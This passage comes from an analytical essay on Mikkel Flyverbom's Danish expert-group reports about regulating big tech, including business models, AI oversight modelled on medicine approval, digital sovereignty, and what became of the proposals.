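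It also helps with responsibility, which Flyverbom lists with power and rights among the difficult questions that digital infrastructures still raise. Ordering often happens without anyone intending the result, but people are often responsible for things they control and did not intend, as a landlord is for a dangerous staircase. In the napalm case, the executives who could overrule the rulebook had the most control and the monitor had the least. Facebook's users share some responsibility for the news feed because they choose to click on the burglary story. But only the company can change how the feed ranks stories, so it is fair to expect it to find out how the ranking affects local news.

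## Democratic control of large technology companies and their AI

If only the company can change how a feed ranks stories, someone outside it has to decide what to demand. The Danish government asked an expert group on big tech, chaired by Flyverbom, for advice on this under an initiative it announced in August 2021. The group published reports on business models in July 2023, AI in February 2024 and digital infrastructure in December 2024. The members made the recommendations jointly, but Flyverbom alone signed the prefaces, so they are better evidence of what he thinks.

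### Business models built on data and attention

In his foreword to the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Democratic Control over Big Tech Business Models* (2023), Flyverbom attributes many digital problems, including those affecting children's well-being and public debate, to how large technology companies make money, weak regulation and poor enforcement. He wants the sort of rules that other industries already follow, such as risk assessments, product declarations and age limits that work.

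The group argues that a company offering a seemingly free service earns its money from advertisers, who pay more if it can predict what each user will do. The company therefore wants as much data as possible, and it gets more the longer people stay. This gives it a reason to add autoplay, endless scrolling and reminders that users are missing out, and to promote provocative posts because people react to them quickly.

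Most of the 13 recommendations are meant to weaken one of these links. Users should be able to refuse data collection for profiling and tracking and still use the service. As Flyverbom said in Copenhagen Business School's *Expert group ready to tighten social media regulations*, "We must be allowed to say no to data harvesting." The recommendations also say that features that keep people on a platform should be off by default, and that users should switch on each one separately. A "neutrality button" would replace the personalized feed with posts in chronological order. Companies would have to assess the effects of their algorithms before launching them.

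The group's most radical proposal is a ban on profiling, but its scope is unclear. The group first recommends a blanket ban on the automatic processing of personal data on big tech services, which would presumably end personalized feeds. It then explains the ban as an extension of a rule in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which bans advertising targeted at minors through profiling, to people of every age. That extension would not affect personalized feeds. The narrower reading makes more sense, because nobody would need a neutrality button if personalized feeds were illegal.

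The group also suggests considering whether to stop users from sharing a reported post while the platform reviews it. This could slow the spread of abuse, but it looks risky because it would let anyone temporarily block the sharing of an opponent's post by reporting it. Under such a rule, a few complaints could have stopped Norwegians from sharing the napalm photograph, even if Facebook had later decided to allow it.

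The group admits that the evidence of harm is mixed. It cites figures from 2023 showing that Danish children aged 9 to 14 spent an hour and 18 minutes a day on TikTok, although the age limit was 13. But it says that research on social media and well-being gives no clear picture, and that research on polarization is inconclusive. It appeals to a precautionary principle, under which the state protects users until researchers know more. That principle is a good reason to turn off autoplay, which barely inconveniences users because they can turn it back on, but a weaker reason for a ban that would take away much of an industry's income.

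### AI and the comparison with medicines

The second report contains another 13 recommendations. The group asked for labels on AI-generated content, for chatbots to be off by default for children, and for researchers and authorities to have access to the data that companies use to train their models.

In his preface, Flyverbom compares the regulation of AI with that of medicines. The comparison holds best for the burden of proof. A drug company has to show a regulator that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and the regulator can examine the trial results. Once the drug is on sale, doctors report side effects, and the regulator can withdraw it. A regulator could similarly require a company that wanted to offer children a companion chatbot to test how it answers a teenager who writes about self-harm. The regulator would see the bad answers as well as the good ones, and could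 keep the product off the market.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for general-purpose systems. A drug has a known composition, and the regulator approves it for particular conditions. People use the same chatbot for homework, legal advice and company, and a test of one use reveals little about the others. The developer may also change the model a month after the test. A regulator could require a new test for every update, which would be very slow, or only for changes large enough to matter, which are hard to identify in advance.

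Some of the harms that worry the group also can't be measured with anything like a drug trial. Researchers can give a chatbot to half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves' moods. They can't easily test a platform's effect on Danish public debate this way, because the politicians it helps to elect also govern people who never use it.

Expensive approval would also favor large companies over small ones, as it does in the drug industry, which is awkward for a group that wants big tech to be less dominant. The medicine model therefore seems most useful for products with a definite purpose and vulnerable users, such as software that reads X-rays or a chatbot sold to children.

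### Digital infrastructure, water and roads

The third report turns from the companies' products to society's dependence on big tech for digital infrastructure, meaning the networks, data centers, software and platforms that a society needs to function daily. It sets out seven principles for reducing that dependence. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Third report from government expert group, headed by MSC Professor Mikkel Flyverbom* (2025), Flyverbom objects to the companies' control because they focus on technology and profit, and do not necessarily give priority to protecting citizens or to democratic values.

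This is part of a wider debate about digital sovereignty, a society's ability to control the digital systems it relies on. In *Redaktionelt forord*, the introduction to a Danish journal issue on AI and democracy, Just (2026) writes that Danes used to worry mainly about the companies' size and business models, but now also worry about the companies' ties to an American government that behaves less and less like Denmark's closest ally.

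In his preface, Flyverbom compares digital systems with water and roads. A town usually has one water supply, so residents who dislike the supplier can't switch. The public therefore sets standards and plans for breakdowns. A municipality that keeps its email, payroll and school records with one cloud company is in a similar position to those residents. If the company doubles its price, or a foreign government orders it to suspend the service, the municipality can't quickly move everything elsewhere. Because the municipality can't easily avoid the company's decisions, the company has some power to govern it.

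But people disagree about what makes a news feed good, which almost nobody does about water. A state that supervised the feed as closely as the water would influence what citizens read about the state. This objection is weak against public control of data storage or digital identification, but strong against public control of social media.

Denmark can't own every layer of its digital systems the way it can own all of its water pipes. These layers, which Just describes as a "stack", include hardware, software, storage, research and patents. A Danish cloud company would probably still run on foreign chips. Sovereignty is therefore a matter of degree, and a government has to choose which dependencies it most needs to remove.

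Flyverbom seems to recognize this. At a Danish hearing on social media and search engines in September 2025, he first proposed a study of who owns and controls each part of the country's digital infrastructure. According to the organizers' summary, Digitalt Kompas' *Eksperternes specifikke forslag fra høring om sociale medier og søgemaskiner*, he also called for public investment in new communication systems, as with roads and the power grid. He wanted the public sector to separate itself from American and Chinese infrastructure so that there would be no "parasites" inside its systems. That word, which may be the organizers' rather than his, is unfair to a supplier that does what an authority pays it to do. The study is a better idea, because a ministry might replace its word processor in a year but need ten years to replace a database that hundreds of other programs use.

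### What happened to the proposals

The government acted fastest on protecting children. The group wanted to raise the age at which companies can process someone's data without parental consent from 13 to 16, but Danish law set it at 15.

In November 2025 the government went further and announced an agreement to ban social media for children under 15 (Keaten, 2025, *Denmark to ban social media for anyone under 15 years old*). The news agency UNB reported that three coalition parties and two opposition parties supported the ban, that it could become law by mid-2026, and that parents might be able to let their children use social media from the age of 13. But in July 2026 France became the first EU country to enact such a ban, according to Holmberg's (2026) *French lawmakers approve social media ban for children*. Denmark still had only a plan at that point, as PBS's *French lawmakers pass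 sweeping social media ban for children under 15* also noted.

In 2023 the group asked for effective age checks and for services that were safe for children, while leaving room for adults and for children's freedom of expression. It did not recommend a ban like this. A ban does not change the business model that Flyverbom blames, so a child who joins at fifteen gets the same autoplay and profiling unless other rules have changed them.

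The ban also depends on the age checks that the group wanted. UNB cites the authorities' figure that about 98% of Danish children under 13 already have social media profiles, even though many platforms bar them. The group conceded that children would get around the checks with their parents' help or through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. It answered that some children also get alcohol and tobacco, and that the law still sends a signal. That is reasonable, but online age checks could leave companies with copies of users' identity documents, which shops don't usually keep. This matters a good deal to people who want companies to hold less data.

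Researchers have gained some access to data. The DSA already gave them a right to data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children's health. EU rules that took effect in October 2025 let approved researchers apply for data the platforms don't publish. That December, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. The group had also wanted researchers to be able to study subjects outside those risks, and media organizations to get the data that platforms hold about them. At the hearing in 2025, Flyverbom was still asking for better access for researchers and media producers.

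The public sector's dependence on large technology companies has changed least. DataEthics.eu's *Her er de konkrete råd til regeringen ang. tech-giganterne* reports that when the group presented its third report, the digital minister, Caroline Stage, said the government had now acknowledged the dependence but that escaping it would not happen overnight. One of the group's members belonged to DataEthics.eu. Stage promised to put digital competitiveness on the agenda of Denmark's EU presidency in 2025.

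The government wants to use a lot more AI. Its AI task force aims to free up the equivalent of 30,000 full-time public employees by 2035, according to Just. If authorities buy the systems from the companies they already depend on, those companies will become harder to leave. Flyverbom may be able to make this point to the task force, since the notes to a 2026 podcast list him as a member of an expert group connected with it.

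Individual Danes probably won't solve the problem by themselves. In a representative survey that Just summarizes, people wanted the authorities and the companies to take responsibility. They also accepted some responsibility themselves and thought deleting social media could be effective, but they were less willing to do it. This supports Flyverbom's preference for changing the rules, although he also appeals to individuals. In January 2026 the news agency Ritzau published three reasons he gave for quitting the tech giants, in Hjortlund's article *Professor* (2026).

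### Cost, investment and weaker alternatives

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, made the best-known case against more regulation in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. He argued that Europe has too many rules for technology companies, around 100 laws by his count, and that they are especially hard on young firms trying to grow. A large company can hire more lawyers, but a firm of twelve people may have to choose between a lawyer and an engineer. Investors who expect this will put their money elsewhere, leaving Europe with fewer alternatives to American companies. Draghi shares Flyverbom's aim of making Europe less dependent on those companies, but he expects many of the rules to work against it.

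Flyverbom disagrees, and at the hearing he called for more rules, arguing that the monopolies have in effect ended competition. He said European companies would be better placed to compete if buyers insisted on particular values and specifications. This could work for public contracts, because the state is a large customer and can pay for what it wants. It is less convincing for social media, because people mostly use the platforms their friends use.

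Other speakers shared his worries but wanted different solutions. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's former competition commissioner, thought the existing laws were good and Europe needed to enforce them consistently. The journalist Peter Christian Bech-Nielsen wanted authorities to buy European and wanted lighter compliance rules for small and medium-sized European firms. He admitted that favoring them would hurt and could bring higher tariffs.

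Vestager's point is a serious one for the group, which wrote in 2023 that many of the companies' practices might already be unlawful. If so, another law could add little. Most big tech companies in Europe have registered in Ireland, so the Danish authorities often have to ask the Irish ones to act. The group saw this problem and wanted the Commission to enforce data protection against the companies directly. That seems to me a better use of political effort than a new ban, at least until somebody has tried to enforce the existing laws.

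The group's mandate included pointing out the possible positive and negative consequences of its proposals, but the first report contains little about the negative ones and no estimate of costs. For example, it doesn't explain how a platform would pay for itself if users could refuse profiling without losing the service. The company could sell advertisements that match the page instead of the person, as newspapers do, but these may earn less. It could also charge a fee, which would be hardest on the poorest users. The group also avoided a fixed definition of big tech so that it wouldn't focus on particular companies. That is fine for a discussion, but a law needs a threshold, which would determine how much of the cost falls on small firms.

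The best reply to Draghi is that dependence also costs money, because a customer who can't leave has to accept the next price rise. Some of the income that regulation would destroy comes from keeping people online longer than they want to be, and those people lose nothing if it disappears. But these replies don't show that a European alternative will be any good. Staff at a hospital that moves to a worse system will have less time for patients, so it is fair to ask for evidence from a small trial before moving every hospital.

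### Flyverbom's position on advanced AI

The group stated in its 2024 report that it did not address artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its work concerned corporate power, children, information and people's rights. Flyverbom's later statements have the same focus. At the 2025 hearing, he argued that the technological infrastructure was out of step with the values Danes build their society on, and that AI was speeding this up.

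In the podcast *On the politics of the digital domain* (Rindom, 2026), Flyverbom discussed "alignment", meaning the fit between technology, business and society. AI safety researchers use the word for getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A feed that keeps a child watching until midnight may be aligned in the researchers' sense, because it does what its developer intended, and still fit badly with society.

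Neither the summary of his proposals at the hearing nor the podcast's published description mentions the danger of people losing control of advanced AI. The authority he proposes, which could inspect a model before its release, could still help by looking for dangerous abilities as well as harm to children. But requiring a Danish or European owner would do little if the owner can't control the system.

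### Labels, data access and the transparency formula

Flyverbom rejects the transparency formula, yet the group he chaired asked for labels, explanations and access to data, all of which provide more information.

Some of its proposals don't depend on the formula. If autoplay is off by default, a user benefits without reading or understanding anything. The same is true of a chatbot that a child can't open until somebody switches it on.

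The proposals about consent are harder to defend. The group points out that people don't understand the terms they accept, and recommends explaining each feature in plain language and asking for separate consent to it. People may click through these requests without reading them, as they do with cookie notices. Keeping features off by default protects people who ignore the explanation, but a company that wants them to turn on autoplay will presumably keep asking.

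Labels on AI-generated content are closest to the formula. They can work when the information is simple and viewers can use it, as with the commissions that Brandeis wanted bankers to disclose. Someone who sees a label on a fake video of a minister resigning knows not to believe it. But a swindler won't add the label, and people who get used to labels may trust an unlabeled fake more.

The charge of inconsistency is weakest against data access, because giving data to people who can interpret it is different from publishing it for everyone. The 2023 report cites cases in which users who searched for health and fitness got recommendations for material on self-harm and anorexia. A parent could learn little about this from a published description of the algorithm, but a research team with the right data could compare thousands of accounts and find out how often it happens and to whom. An authority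 could then order the company to change the recommendations, and the researchers could check whether the change had worked.

This meets the conditions the formula assumes, since somebody can understand the information and somebody else can act on it. But selection remains a problem, as Flyverbom's account of visibility management would suggest. The group complained that researchers' access under the DSA covered only what the companies considered systemic risks. A company that decides which risks count can disclose everything about those risks and still withhold information about others. Researchers therefore need to be able to choose their own questions, and the authority needs a way to check that the data are complete.
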